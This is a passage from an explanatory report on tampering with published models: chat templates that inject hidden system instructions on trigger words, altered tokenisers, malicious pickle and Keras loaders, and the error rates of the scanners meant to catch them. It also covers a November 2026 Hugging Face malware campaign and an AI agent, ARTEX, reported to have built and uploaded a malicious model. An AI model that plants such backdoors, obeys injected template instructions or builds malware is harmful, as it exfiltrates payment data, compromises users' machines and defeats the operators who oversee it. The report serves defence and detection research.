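They also altered the templates of two working agents. The shopping agent's template was triggered when the latest message contained the words "Card Number" and "CVV", which the checkout page supplied. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the test card's details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three trials that did not reach the checkout. The coding agent added a hostile script to a web application in all five trials in which the developer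 asked it to "make it production ready". These trials show that the attack can work in real software, but there were too few to estimate how often it would.

### An instruction that is always present

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, use a simpler design. Their template does not test the user's message. It adds the same sentence to the system text at every call:

s′ = s + I

Here s is the operator's system text and I is the added sentence, an instruction to give a certain label to any text that includes a certain trigger. The language model therefore has to notice the trigger itself, whereas Fogel's template detects its trigger with an exact text search. Neither attack changes the weights, but this one succeeds only if the model both notices the trigger and applies the label.

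Wang and colleagues tried this on tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was either the meaningless word "cf" or the sentence "I watched this movie". The next table shows the share of texts containing "cf" that received the attacker's label. The test sets contained equal numbers of texts from each class, so a perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would give that label to 50 per cent of the film reviews and 16.67 per cent of the product reviews.

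| Model | Film reviews, two classes | Product reviews, six classes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 99.62% | 35.58% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 88.87% | 46.33% |
| Mistral-Small | 100.00% | 16.58% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.00% | 30.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.00% | 92.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.00% | 99.83% |

For Mistral-Small, the attack always worked on film reviews and had no visible effect on product reviews. For the last two rows, Wang and colleagues typed the sentence into the system prompt instead of altering the template, because outsiders cannot edit the template of a model that runs on its owner's servers. Those rows show how strong models treat a system instruction, and they support the idea that the attack works better on models that follow instructions better.

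Because the sentence is always present, it can also affect ordinary inputs. On messages without the trigger, Mistral-Small's accuracy at recognising spam fell from 77.25 to 51.75 per cent, which is close to guessing. Most of the other changes were small, and some were improvements. The design is also easier to detect, because anyone who prints the finished string for any message will see the added sentence.

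### Why sandboxes and input filters miss it

A sandbox, or restricted environment, stops templates from running code, as they could through the llama-cpp-python flaw, but it doesn't stop them from adding text. Cyber Security News describes a similar flaw from 2026 in the SGLang engine, CVE-2026-5760, in which one function rendered templates without a sandbox, so an attacker could use a malicious GGUF file to take over the server. A template can insert a sentence without access to files, the network or Python. It needs only the text comparisons that legitimate templates also use, so blocking those comparisons would break ordinary models.

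Input filters check for signs of manipulation in the user's message, or in the documents and tool results that an agent retrieves. In the gardening example, the filter would receive "What should I plant in spring?" and find nothing suspicious, because the template adds the extra sentence later, in the place reserved for trusted instructions.

Fogel and colleagues tried four such defences. On AgentDojo, marking retrieved text as untrusted brought no measurable improvement. On Agent Security Bench, two ways of separating the user's task from other text lowered the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B only from 83.0 per cent to 78.7 and 82.0 per cent. The fourth defence, which warns the model to ignore injected instructions, lowered it to 36.2 per cent, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

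A filter could instead check the finished string, which contains the inserted text. It would need to distinguish that text from the operator's own instructions, for example by rendering the same conversation with a trusted template and comparing the results. But an operator who has a trusted template can run the model with it. The llama.cpp server can load a template from a separate file, and the researchers used this option to supply the altered template in the shopping test.

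### Comparing the template with the publisher's

Hub operators do not make this comparison. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and the platform's scanners flagged none of them, although the only published evidence is a screenshot for one model. The scanners check for malware and unsafe loading code, and a template is plain text. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models, replied that users are responsible for the models they download.

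Fogel and colleagues released a small program that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and lists every line that differs. The trusted copy has to come from the publisher, and the other has to be the file that the engine will load, because a repository can also hold a separate template that differs from the embedded one. An inserted condition then appears as extra lines, whatever its trigger and even if the code is disguised, because the program only compares text.

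A hash comparison flags every legitimate change to a template as well as malicious ones. Organisations add their own instructions or safety rules, and volunteers repair faulty templates. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a replacement for the official templates of several Qwen models, has reached version 22.3 and lists fixes for rendering errors and stalled agents. In a separate experiment, Fogel and colleagues added safety rules to the templates and system prompts of seven models, and the average share of harmful requests refused rose from 61 to 73 per cent.

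The developer of *ggufdoctor* surveyed 400 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face for such differences on 3 September 2026, with at most two per uploader. Only 185 could be compared with their source model. Of the rest, 71 named no source, 59 named one that no longer exists on the hub, 23 had a source behind a licence agreement, and 21 had a source without a template. Most of the remainder were not chat models. Users of many popular files therefore have no reference template to compare with.

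Of the 185, 26 (14.1 per cent, or 26.8 per cent when weighted by downloads) produced a different string from the source model's template for at least one test conversation. Twenty of the 26 differed when the conversation involved tools, and one was Qwen's own GGUF release. The developer attributes such differences to bug fixes, added tool support and accidents. If that is right, a check that flagged every difference would falsely flag at least one in seven popular models.

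The survey compared the strings that the templates produced instead of the templates' text, which avoids flagging changes in spacing or wording that have no effect. But the checker uses ten fixed conversations, so a template triggered by "please answer precisely" will pass unless one of them contains that phrase. Comparing strings would expose Wang and colleagues' sentence, which appears every time, but would usually miss the conditional insertion that Fogel and colleagues tested. Comparing the templates' text and having someone read the lines that differ is therefore the better security check.

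### Searching for suspicious logic

Without a trusted copy for comparison, an examiner has to judge the template alone. Fogel and colleagues propose searching for templates that combine three features: a loop over the messages, a condition that tests the user's text for a particular string, and text that is added to the system text depending on that condition. Each feature has ordinary uses, but the combination is unusual, particularly when the added text is worded as a command or contains a web address. They write that this search would have caught both of the altered files they considered, but two files are too few to give a detection rate. The search would miss Wang and colleagues' template, which has no condition on the user's text.

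An attacker can also rewrite the same logic so that it does not match the pattern, for instance by disguising the trigger string. Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that this defeats simple pattern searches.

The most extensive error figures come from *c4nary*, an open-source program that analyses a template's structure without running it. In 2026, its developer applied its strictest template rules to 137,698 templates from Hugging Face. The rules flagged 28 repositories, and the developer's own review found no false alarms among them. In earlier tests, milder warnings, which only mark a template for manual checking, occurred at a rate of 0.29 per cent, or about three per 1,000 models.

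These figures cover only false alarms. The developer gives no miss rate, and nobody knows how many of the templates that passed had been altered. To measure the miss rate, a researcher would have to run the program on a mix of clean templates and known altered ones, including disguised ones, and count how many of the altered ones it found. According to the *c4nary* documentation, a hidden instruction can escape detection if its wording avoids the expressions on the program's lists.

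Another option is to ask a language model to check the template. Wang and colleagues showed GPT-4o 40 altered templates, five times each, and asked whether they contained harmful instructions. It flagged them in 15 of 200 attempts and never flagged a clean template. The inserted sentences only told a model how to classify certain texts, which does not sound harmful out of context. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger model with a more specific question might do better.

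Fogel and his co-author Omer Hofman plan to release a scanner with a trained classifier at a conference on 6 November 2026. The talk summary published by OWASP (2026), a software-security organisation, gives no error rates.

### Altered tokeniser files

The finished string then passes through the tokeniser, so someone who alters the tokeniser can change what the model reads even when the template is genuine. A tokeniser typically normalises the text, for example by replacing different forms of the same character with one standard form. It then splits the text into pieces and looks up each piece's number in the vocabulary. The program later uses the same vocabulary to turn the model's reply back into text.

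Suppose someone swaps the vocabulary entries for "left" and "right". When a user asks which hand most people write with, the model produces the number it learned for "right", and the program prints "left". Simple tests, such as asking the model to repeat the word "left", can miss the change because the swap affects both the input and the output, so the reply looks normal.

An altered normalisation rule affects only the input. A rule that replaces one phrase with another leaves all other text unchanged, so the phrase acts as a trigger. *c4nary* checks for such rules, hidden special tokens, and duplicate or lookalike versions of the markers that separate system text from user text. It also checks the generation settings, where a list of forbidden tokens could prevent a model from writing the words it normally uses to refuse a request. Forbidding tokens is a postprocessing change, but the setting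 is stored in the same group of small text files.

To check for an altered tokeniser, an examiner needs the publisher's copy and can compare the two vocabularies entry by entry. Printing the finished string will not reveal the change, because tokenisation happens afterwards. Converting the tokens back to text with the altered vocabulary will not reveal a swapped pair either, because this reverses the swap. A difference in vocabulary is harder to justify than an edited template, because training ties each token number to a particular piece of text and the model works properly only if the two still match. The examiner also needs to compare the normalisation rules directly, since a few test sentences may not contain the phrase that a rule replaces.

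The evidence on tokenisers is much weaker than the evidence on templates. The large test of *c4nary* covered only its template rules, and the tool's documentation gives no error rates for the tokeniser checks.

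## How can code that runs at loading alter inputs and outputs, and do scanners find it?

Code that runs at loading can replace any step of the pipeline in memory, whereas a chat template can only change text. In most cases researchers have studied, this code comes from a pickle file.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, explain how Python reads such a file. It follows the instructions in order and keeps its unfinished work on a stack, which is a pile of objects. Each instruction takes what it needs from the top of the pile and puts its result back there. Most instructions only add a number or a piece of text. Others import a function or class by name, call it, or alter an object that already exists. A simplified file could rebuild a layer with two weights like this:

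| Instruction | What is on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Import the class "Layer" | The class |
| Add an empty list of arguments | The class and the list |
| Call the class with those arguments | A new, empty layer |
| Add the weights 0.4 and 0.7 | The layer and the weights |
| Store the weights in the layer | The finished layer |
| Stop | Nothing; Python gives the layer to the program |

The format allows any name in the first row. If that name refers to a function that runs system commands, Python imports the function, and the call in the third row runs the command before the program receives a model.

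Safer formats have not yet replaced pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of those repositories (9.3 per cent). Their publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

### How a wrapper changes the answers

Most known malicious pickle files attack the computer that loads them. An attacker could instead use the same access to change the model's answers, because Python lets running code replace a function with another of the same name.

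Suppose a shop uses a model to predict delivery times, and its program calls a function named "predict". Code that runs at loading can keep the original function f and put a new function g in its place:

g(x) = b(x, f(a(x)))

`a` edits the input before the model receives it, and `b` edits the output before the shop's program receives it. The replacement is called a wrapper because it surrounds the original. If `a` changes nothing and `b` adds two days whenever the parcel is going to Oslo, a prediction of three days for Oslo reaches the shop as five. Predictions for other destinations stay the same. The wrapper is a backdoor triggered by the destination, and the trained weights are exactly those the publisher released.

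The security company Trail of Bits published an attack of this kind in 2024 under the name Sleepy Pickle. Defenders also use wrappers. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) built a detection tool called ModelShield, which replaces the loading and inference functions of 17 machine-learning frameworks with versions that do the same work and also keep a record. Programs that call the replaced functions work as before, which is also why a hostile wrapper is hard to notice from the outside.

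According to Qin and colleagues, pickle instructions can also alter objects outside the model they are rebuilding. Code that replaced a function in a shared library would affect every other model that the program ran using that library.

A wrapper leaves traces both in the pickle file, which contains instructions that go beyond rebuilding the model, and in memory, where the name "predict" refers to a function that the publisher did not write. Comparing the weights with the publisher's would not reveal either trace. As with an added branch in a graph, copying only the weights into a model built from trusted code removes the wrapper. However, getting the weights still requires opening the pickle file, which needs an isolated machine or a loader that rejects unknown functions.

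### Code in Keras, TensorFlow and repository files

Code can also enter the pipeline by routes other than pickle. The routes differ in when the code runs and what the user has to do first.

| Source of the code | When it runs | What the user does | What can restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | At loading, and later if it leaves a wrapper | Loads the file | PyTorch's weights-only mode |
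| Keras Lambda layer | When the model runs | Loads the model and uses it | Keras's safe mode |
| Operation in a SavedModel | When the model runs | Loads the model and uses it | A sandbox around the program |
| Script in the repository | When a program imports it | Lets the program import it | Reading the script first, or a sandbox |

A Lambda layer can change a model's answer without a wrapper because it sits between two other layers, taking values from one and passing its own result to the next. Developers also use these layers for harmless steps such as rescaling an image, so finding one is weak evidence of tampering. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which scanners flagged harmless models for containing a Lambda layer and missed other files that were malicious.

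Keras's safe mode is meant to block unsafe code at loading, but researchers have found several ways around it. CVE-2025-1550 let a file in the newer Keras format run code with safe mode on and without a Lambda layer. CVE-2025-9906 let a file use Keras's own loading code to switch safe mode off. Digregorio and colleagues found another gap while testing harmless models. One type of Keras layer loads a TensorFlow SavedModel from elsewhere, and safe mode did not block that model's operations. The Keras team confirmed the problem and said it already knew about it.

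PyTorch's weights-only mode allows a pickle file to call only the functions needed to load weights. When Digregorio and colleagues tested it on 254 harmless and 80 malicious files, it blocked all the malicious files but also 96 (37.8 per cent) of the harmless ones. Many of those 96 files hold a complete model, including its architecture, and rebuilding the model requires functions that the mode blocks. Users who need such a model have a reason to turn the protection off, so the researchers disabled both PyTorch's and Keras's restrictions in their experiments.

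Nabeel and Starov gave the source code of TensorFlow 2.18 to an agent built on a language model and told it to find operations that remain in a SavedModel and can read or write files, or send or receive data over a network. They then checked its findings by hand. Several of the operations it found have innocent purposes. One prints text and can append it to a file, and another helps with debugging and can send data to a different computer.

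Nabeel and Starov wrote two demonstrations, one that sends a secret file to an outside server and one that places a script on the user's disk. Their printed code relies partly on Python functions, which a SavedModel does not store, so it might fail on someone else's machine. Four demonstrations that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025 provide firmer evidence, because Digregorio's and Ali's teams both ran them and recorded the harmful activity.

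These operations could also change a model's answers while its graph and weights stay the same. If the model reads a table from disk or receives data from a server, a change to that table or data can change the result. An auditor who examined only the model's own files would not see the cause. Nabeel and Starov did not test this use.

Repository scripts have received less attention than model files. Digregorio and colleagues point out that distributing only the weights moves the problem elsewhere, because users still need the architecture, any custom layers and the preprocessing code. A preprocessing script is expected to edit inputs, so malicious edits need no disguise, and scanners that open only the weights file do not read the script. MalHug, a tool presented in *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also examined dataset-loading scripts. According to Ali and Case, it identified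 91 malicious models among more than 705,000.

### Scanners that compare names with a list

The most widely used scanners read a pickle file without running it and list the functions it would import. ModelScan flags functions on a list of forbidden ones. Fickling, which Trail of Bits developed, flags everything outside a short list of allowed functions. PickleScan uses both kinds of list, and Hugging Face runs it on uploaded files alongside an antivirus program. Zhao and colleagues criticise this approach because it checks the names of functions rather than how the code uses those functions.

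The Python function "getattr" fetches a named part of an object. An attacker can use it to reach something dangerous, but YOLO object-detection models also use it during loading to fetch the inference method of their detection component. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all flag these harmless YOLO files.

Of the pickle files in the survey, 8,859 had a scan result on Hugging Face. The hub labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers examined the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. The hub gave no result for another 685 pickle files, so a file without a warning may not have been scanned.

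Qin and colleagues then tested the scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Of the malicious files, 83 came from a collection that earlier researchers had assembled, largely from Hugging Face. Seven were published examples that use unusual packaging, and Qin's team made the other two.

| Scanner | Files it could read, out of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Average time |
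|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 seconds |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 seconds |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 seconds |

The percentages cover only the files each scanner could read, so PickleScan's miss rate of zero makes it look better than it is. None of the three scanners could read the seven files with unusual packaging, all of which were malicious. A user who assumed that a file with no scan result was safe would have loaded them. Fickling's low miss rate also means little, because it flags nearly every file, whether malicious or not.

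Attackers can also choose functions that are missing from the forbidden lists. Ali and Case built 25 pickle samples based on published research. The samples varied in their functions and packaging, but all carried the same payload, which reads a private key. ModelScan detected 9, PickleScan 14 and Fickling 18. ModelAudit, a newer scanner that handles more formats, detected 19. ModelAudit also gave warnings for all four TensorFlow demonstrations by Zhu and colleagues, and ModelScan for two, but both scanners gave the same warnings for harmless models containing the same operations.

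False alarms matter because people learn to ignore them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for projects that mention any of 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged by a public security database. They found 3,757 of the models, or 22.1 per cent, in at least one project. The recurring patterns of code around these models showed no sign that developers checked a model's origin or safety. Developers often bypassed security settings or relied on permissive defaults.

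A flagged model is not necessarily malicious, though. One flagged sentiment classifier, with more than 655,000 downloads, is in the database because its pickle file could run code. Some developers may have seen such a warning and correctly judged the model harmless. The study is better evidence of developers' habits than of how many projects run malicious code.

### Rules based on what a model needs

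Writing a separate list of allowed functions for each library can reduce these errors. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues published in 2025, does this automatically. It analyses a library's source code to find which functions are needed to load a given type of model, then blocks all others while the file loads. The same function can therefore be allowed in a YOLO file and blocked in a file from another library.

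In a test, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files but also refused 51 of the 252 harmless ones, about one in five. According to Qin and colleagues, 36 of the 51 were YOLO models. Ali and Case attribute the refusals to causes such as functions that a library has since renamed, older functions it no longer uses, and additional pickle files that the model opens only when it runs. PickleBall works well against unknown functions because it does not need to recognise an attack, but it relies on a library's current source code, which does not describe every legitimate file that people have saved with that library.

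DITTO, the scanner by Qin and colleagues, examines how a model file uses each function. It lets the usual framework, such as PyTorch, find the pickle instructions in the file, which avoids the problem of unreadable packaging. DITTO intercepts those instructions before Python can execute them and simulates their effect. When the file would import or call a function that isn't on PyTorch's list of safe ones, DITTO puts a placeholder on the stack instead and records which later instructions use it. It then discards the routine steps and uses a language model to assess whether the rest look like ordinary loading.

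In one malicious file from Hugging Face, DITTO reduced the full record of 258 steps to two. One imported a function that runs text as code, and the other called it with the attacker's text. In a YOLO file, the remaining steps only used "getattr" to fetch the inference method, so DITTO passed the file.

On the same 1,051 files, DITTO detected all 92 malicious ones and wrongly flagged an average of seven of the 959 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent. It took 4.2 seconds per file, about four of which were spent running the language model. Discarding the routine steps improved accuracy as well as speed. When the researchers gave the language model the full record, false alarms rose from seven to 50.

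DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model makes the decision. The figures above are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that run a command only to print a message. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. In seven of the 20 false alarms over three runs, the language model's verdict contradicted its explanation. An attacker could also place text in the file to make the language model classify it as safe. One such attempt failed, but the researchers acknowledge that a more sophisticated one might succeed. They also created the benchmark themselves, and no independent team has yet published a test of the tool.

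Nabeel and Starov propose something similar for TensorFlow. Their method extracts the graph from a SavedModel and uses a language model to find operations that can reach files or the network, trace how they connect, and assess whether the combination makes sense. Operations that read files are common, but passing the contents to a network operation is much harder to justify. The proposal addresses the weakness of name lists, but they report no detection rate, false-alarm rate or running time.

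### Recording what a model does to the computer

The alternative is to load the model in an isolated environment and record what happens. To open a file, connect to a server or start another program, a program has to send the operating system a request, known as a system call. A payload that steals a password file therefore needs certain system calls, however the attacker has disguised the code.

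Loading a large model can produce thousands of system calls, most of them harmless, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. Three research groups published different ways to do this in 2026.

Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, argue that scanners make mistakes because they ignore run-time behaviour. Their tool, DynaHug, learns which system calls are normal for a task from harmless models that perform it, then flags any model that departs from the pattern. In Ali and Case's test, a version trained on text-generation models flagged all 336 files, malicious or not, but the files covered many tasks. The result shows how narrowly the learned pattern applies, but it is weak evidence of how well DynaHug works when the tasks match.

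RE-MOAT, a tool by Digregorio and colleagues, uses a list of permitted actions for each framework and each phase, such as loading or inference. An action includes its target, so reading the model file and reading a password file count as different actions. To write the lists, the researchers ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new action by hand. Each list has only 4 to 21 entries. The researchers explain that models vary much less than ordinary programs because the framework carries out most of the operations, and does so in the same way each time.

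In the first experiment, RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks. Four came from Zhu and colleagues, and Digregorio's team built the others using known flaws in Keras and PyTorch and the gap they had found in safe mode. The team then loaded 77,974 real model files from Hugging Face. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and manual checks confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Nobody checked the other 77,951 by hand, so the experiment shows that false alarms are rare but not how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed. Monitoring a model added up to 2.3 seconds for preparation and typically up to about 3.2 seconds for recording.

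Ali and Case take the opposite approach with ModelShield and describe harmful behaviour in 195 patterns. Each pattern is a sequence of actions, such as opening a private key, connecting to an outside address and sending a similar amount of data. The wrappers mentioned earlier link each system call to loading or running the model, which separates the model's activity from the framework's. After loading a model, ModelShield also runs it on an artificial input, such as a random image.

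Ali and Case compared their tool with six others on the 84 malicious and 252 harmless files from the PickleBall study. The times come from their much larger survey of public models.

| Tool | Malicious files detected, out of 84 | Harmless files flagged, out of 252 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | – |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 2.3 seconds |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 0.07 seconds |
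| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 0.06 seconds |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 2.5 seconds |
| DynaHug | 84 | 252 | 3.5 seconds |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 12.3 seconds |

The row for Fickling conflicts with other studies that used largely the same malicious files. Fickling detected two malicious files here, whereas Qin and colleagues report that it missed 1.2 per cent and Digregorio and colleagues report that it missed none. The teams used different versions of the tool and may have differed in how they treated files it could not read. PickleScan's false-alarm rate also differs, at 6 per cent here and 28.7 per cent in Qin's study, which used many more recent files. A scanner's figures therefore apply to one version tested on one collection, and a buyer should not expect them to hold elsewhere.

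ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 files. One was mislabeled and contained no payload. Nine needed software that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield detected five of them after Ali and Case installed that software. Four crashed before doing anything. The other 23 ran but did nothing that matched the patterns for harmful behavior. Of these, 16 only printed a message and four wrote harmless files.

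RE-MOAT had the same difficulty, missing 21 of 80 malicious files under the original labels. Digregorio and colleagues argue that these 21 files pose no threat, since most only print a message. RE-MOAT made no errors once they were relabelled as harmless. The argument is reasonable for a tool that protects computers. But a file that prints "hello" is still evidence that someone has put code where it does not belong. A user who wants the publisher's unaltered model would want to know about it, and the static scanners are better suited to finding such files.

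Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three public hubs in the spring of 2026. It found 41 malicious ones, including two with working malware. PickleScan detected 23 of the 41 and ModelAudit 38. This comparison favours ModelShield because it includes only files that ModelShield flagged. A fairer check used 10,000 of the models. The static scanners together flagged 565, but a manual review found that only eight of these were malicious, so nearly 99 per cent of the warnings were false alarms. ModelShield detected five of the eight and missed the other three. Ali and Case conclude that users need both ModelShield and static scanners.

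They also found that 19 of the 41 malicious files did nothing harmful until the model ran. RE-MOAT can monitor inference, but the survey of 77,974 files by Digregorio and colleagues covered only loading, so it would probably have missed such files.

Running a model once does not rule out a malicious payload either. Ali and Case acknowledge that a payload may wait for a certain input, date or type of computer.

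### Added steps that call no suspicious function

All these tools look mainly for threats to the computer. Digregorio and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks on a model's predictions from the threats they consider. Qin and colleagues list attacks for their benchmark that run commands, connect to a network, manipulate files or steal data. Neither study reports a test on a file whose only effect is to change the model's answers.

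The wrapper in the delivery example should be easier to detect before it is installed than afterwards. To install it, the pickle file has to import or alter something that the model does not need, and a strict list of allowed functions or a scanner like DITTO has a fair chance of detecting that. Once the wrapper is in memory, it can add two days to a number without making a system call, so a tool that records only system calls will not detect the change.

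An attack that adds graph operations or template lines does not need a suspicious import. The selector in *DeepPayload* and the altered chat templates use only operations that ordinary files also contain, and the scanners researchers tried on them gave no warning.

Dynamic analysis does not fill this gap, because calculations inside a model produce no system calls of their own, as Digregorio and colleagues note for matrix operations. HiddenLayer altered a YOLO model so that it stops reporting a person when a cup is in view. The altered model could read the same file as the original and return its list of objects in the same way, except that the person would be missing from the list.

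## Has such tampering been found in published models?

In January 2026, Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models, with about 219,000 files from more than 2,500 accounts. Hodgkinson reports in *Trust at Inference Time* that he searched their chat templates for hidden instructions using Splunk's data-analysis software and found nothing malicious.

GGUF files are often several gigabytes, but the template is near the beginning, with the rest of the metadata. Hodgkinson's program therefore requested only about the first 20 MB of each file, which took around ten seconds per repository. Removing duplicates and irrelevant entries left about 1,200 records. He grouped and compared these until he had about 50 templates worth inspecting. Some uploaders had added their own template to an existing one, others had copied one from a model's documentation, and a few templates contained instructions for formatting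 tool calls.

Fogel warned in 2025 that a repository could display a clean template online while the downloadable file contained a different one. Hodgkinson looked for such mismatches and found some, but they were generally differences in style, structure or intended software. He concluded that template tampering was plausible but that nobody seemed to be exploiting it yet.

### Two campaigns in November 2026

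On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, of the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. They came from two accounts and had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the scan included 226,310 GGUF repositories, so about one in 45,000 was malicious.

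| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious repositories | 2 | 3, with identical models |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| When the template adds text | At every call | When the latest message contains "What is" |
| What the text tells the model | To begin each reply with a certain command | To download a script and run it |
| Who would have to run something | The user | An agent with access to a command line |
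| Location of the malicious program | At the end of the model file | On an outside website |

A new account, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on 22 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Twelve were empty placeholders named after models that were expected soon. The other two offered "uncensored" models, which refuse fewer requests than the originals. Their files were uploaded on 22 and 24 November, each with an 11.47 MB Windows program hidden after the last tensor, but the templates were still clean.

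On 26 November the account replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later. The new version adds a system message, written in French, that tells the model to open every reply with one line of code. A user who runs that line extracts and starts the hidden program, but loading the model or chatting with it does neither.

The program gives its operator remote control of the computer. It takes saved passwords from browsers, looks for two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, records keystrokes and the webcam, and mines cryptocurrency when the machine is idle.

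The account changed the templates days after the upload, so anyone who inspected them on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. Files downloaded before the change contain the hidden program but not the instruction that leads to it. The added instruction is easy to notice because every reply opens with the same unexplained line.

The other account, timdedid, published three copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, aimed at people who work in security. Their template follows the conditional design that Fogel and colleagues had tested in the laboratory, but its trigger, "What is", is a far more common phrase than the ones they chose. When the phrase appears, the template inserts a false system instruction addressed to any agent that can run commands.

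Nobody has shown that this worked. For it to work, the model would have to obey the instructions, and the agent would need permission to act on them. Fogel and colleagues ran their agent tests on models with about 8 billion parameters or more, so their success rates are weak evidence for a model this small. Düzgün could not retrieve the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Both accounts used the template to get malware onto a computer. Neither tried to make a model give subtly wrong answers while everything else stayed normal, the harm that most laboratory work on templates and graphs has measured.

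### Confirmation, downloads and removal

The title of Düzgün's article refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the article explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person can download a model several times, and a download infects nothing until someone or something runs the command. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German AI website KIberblick, notes that the number of infected computers is unknown, so it could be zero.

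Reports of the removal differ by a day or two. Düzgün wrote on 27 November that all five repositories were still online. In an article dated 28 November, Faisal wrote that Hugging Face had disabled them for breaching its content policy, after the count reached 2,807. In *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, 黃 gives the same count but dates the full removal to 29 November. KIberblick queried Hugging Face's interface that day and found all five disabled. Hugging Face does not appear to have published a statement, so this query is the best confirmation available.

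KIberblick also found a copy of a timdedid model in Ollama's public library, where it was still available on 29 November and had 173 downloads. Its hash matched the one Düzgün had published for the malicious file, which independently confirms that the file existed and had spread to a second platform. KIberblick compared hashes without downloading the model, so it did not confirm what the file does. The description of the Windows program therefore rests on Düzgün's analysis. The other articles repeat that analysis, sometimes with errors. For example, 黃 describes the first Mir2k uploads as completely clean, which could lead an early downloader to keep a file that contains the program.

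Düzgün also publishes gguf-radar, a free tool that checks GGUF files for suspicious templates and extra bytes, so he has some interest in drawing attention to the threat. The published hashes and detection rules make the claims easier to check than a vendor's unsupported warning. KIberblick did not test gguf-radar and advises people to read its code before using it.

According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. File size may be part of the reason. KIberblick says Hugging Face scans only files under 2 GB for viruses. One of the Mir2k models has 9 billion parameters, which would take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each.

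### Why the counts differ, and what a scan can miss

Hodgkinson listed 50 templates, far fewer than the 3,130 distinct ones that Fogel and colleagues counted in April 2026. The three months between the surveys explain little of the difference, because Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* reports around 2,600 for January, the same month as Hodgkinson's data.

The two numbers measure different things. An exact comparison counts two templates as distinct even if they differ by a single space, whereas Hodgkinson's 50 are what remained after he grouped similar records and set aside those that needed no further attention. He also took metadata from roughly 156,000 files, while Fogel and colleagues counted 1.8 million, because a repository often offers the same model at several levels of precision. His file count is about one per repository. If he took one file from each,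 he could have missed an altered file stored alongside clean ones.

Grouping could also hide tampering, because a template with an added trigger looks very much like the original and might be grouped with it. A person reading 50 templates would probably notice the change, but only if the altered copy was among them. Hodgkinson does not describe his grouping rules in enough detail to tell whether it would have been.

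Both scans covered a whole hub, or most of it, so chance plays little part in their results. The uncertainty comes from the detection method. If a method finds a share d of all malicious files and the scan turns up n of them, the likely total is

N ≈ n / d

Düzgün's five findings would suggest a total of ten malicious files if the method catches half of them, and 100 if it catches one in 20. Nobody has measured the detection rate, d, for either survey. The formula doesn't help with Hodgkinson's survey, which had no findings, because it gives a total of zero for any d.

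The surveys also covered different parts of the model files. Hodgkinson read the start of each file, which is enough to find a template but would have missed a program attached to the end, so his null result does not show whether any of the files hid malware that way.

A scan also shows a hub at only one moment. If Düzgün had scanned a day earlier, the two Mir2k templates would still have been clean, and only the extra bytes could have exposed those files. Other uploads had been removed before the scan. On 24 November, a new account published a fake Llama model whose chat template tried to run code on the user's machine. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by the software-security company JFrog, which concluded that an AI agent called ARTEX had built and uploaded the model. The model's code stole passwords and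 keys, and the first ones it stole were the agent's own, during a test run. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories on 24 November, two days before Düzgün's scan, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

*Canary*, a web page about another audit, claims 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, with no false positives. This seems to contradict Hodgkinson's result, but both could be right if the templates were uploaded after January, or if some of the 24 were researchers' demonstrations that were not on his list. The similar names suggest a link with *c4nary*, the template checker whose strictest rules flagged 28 repositories, so the figures of 24 and 28 may well come from the same project and should not count as separate evidence.

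### Telling a test upload from an attack

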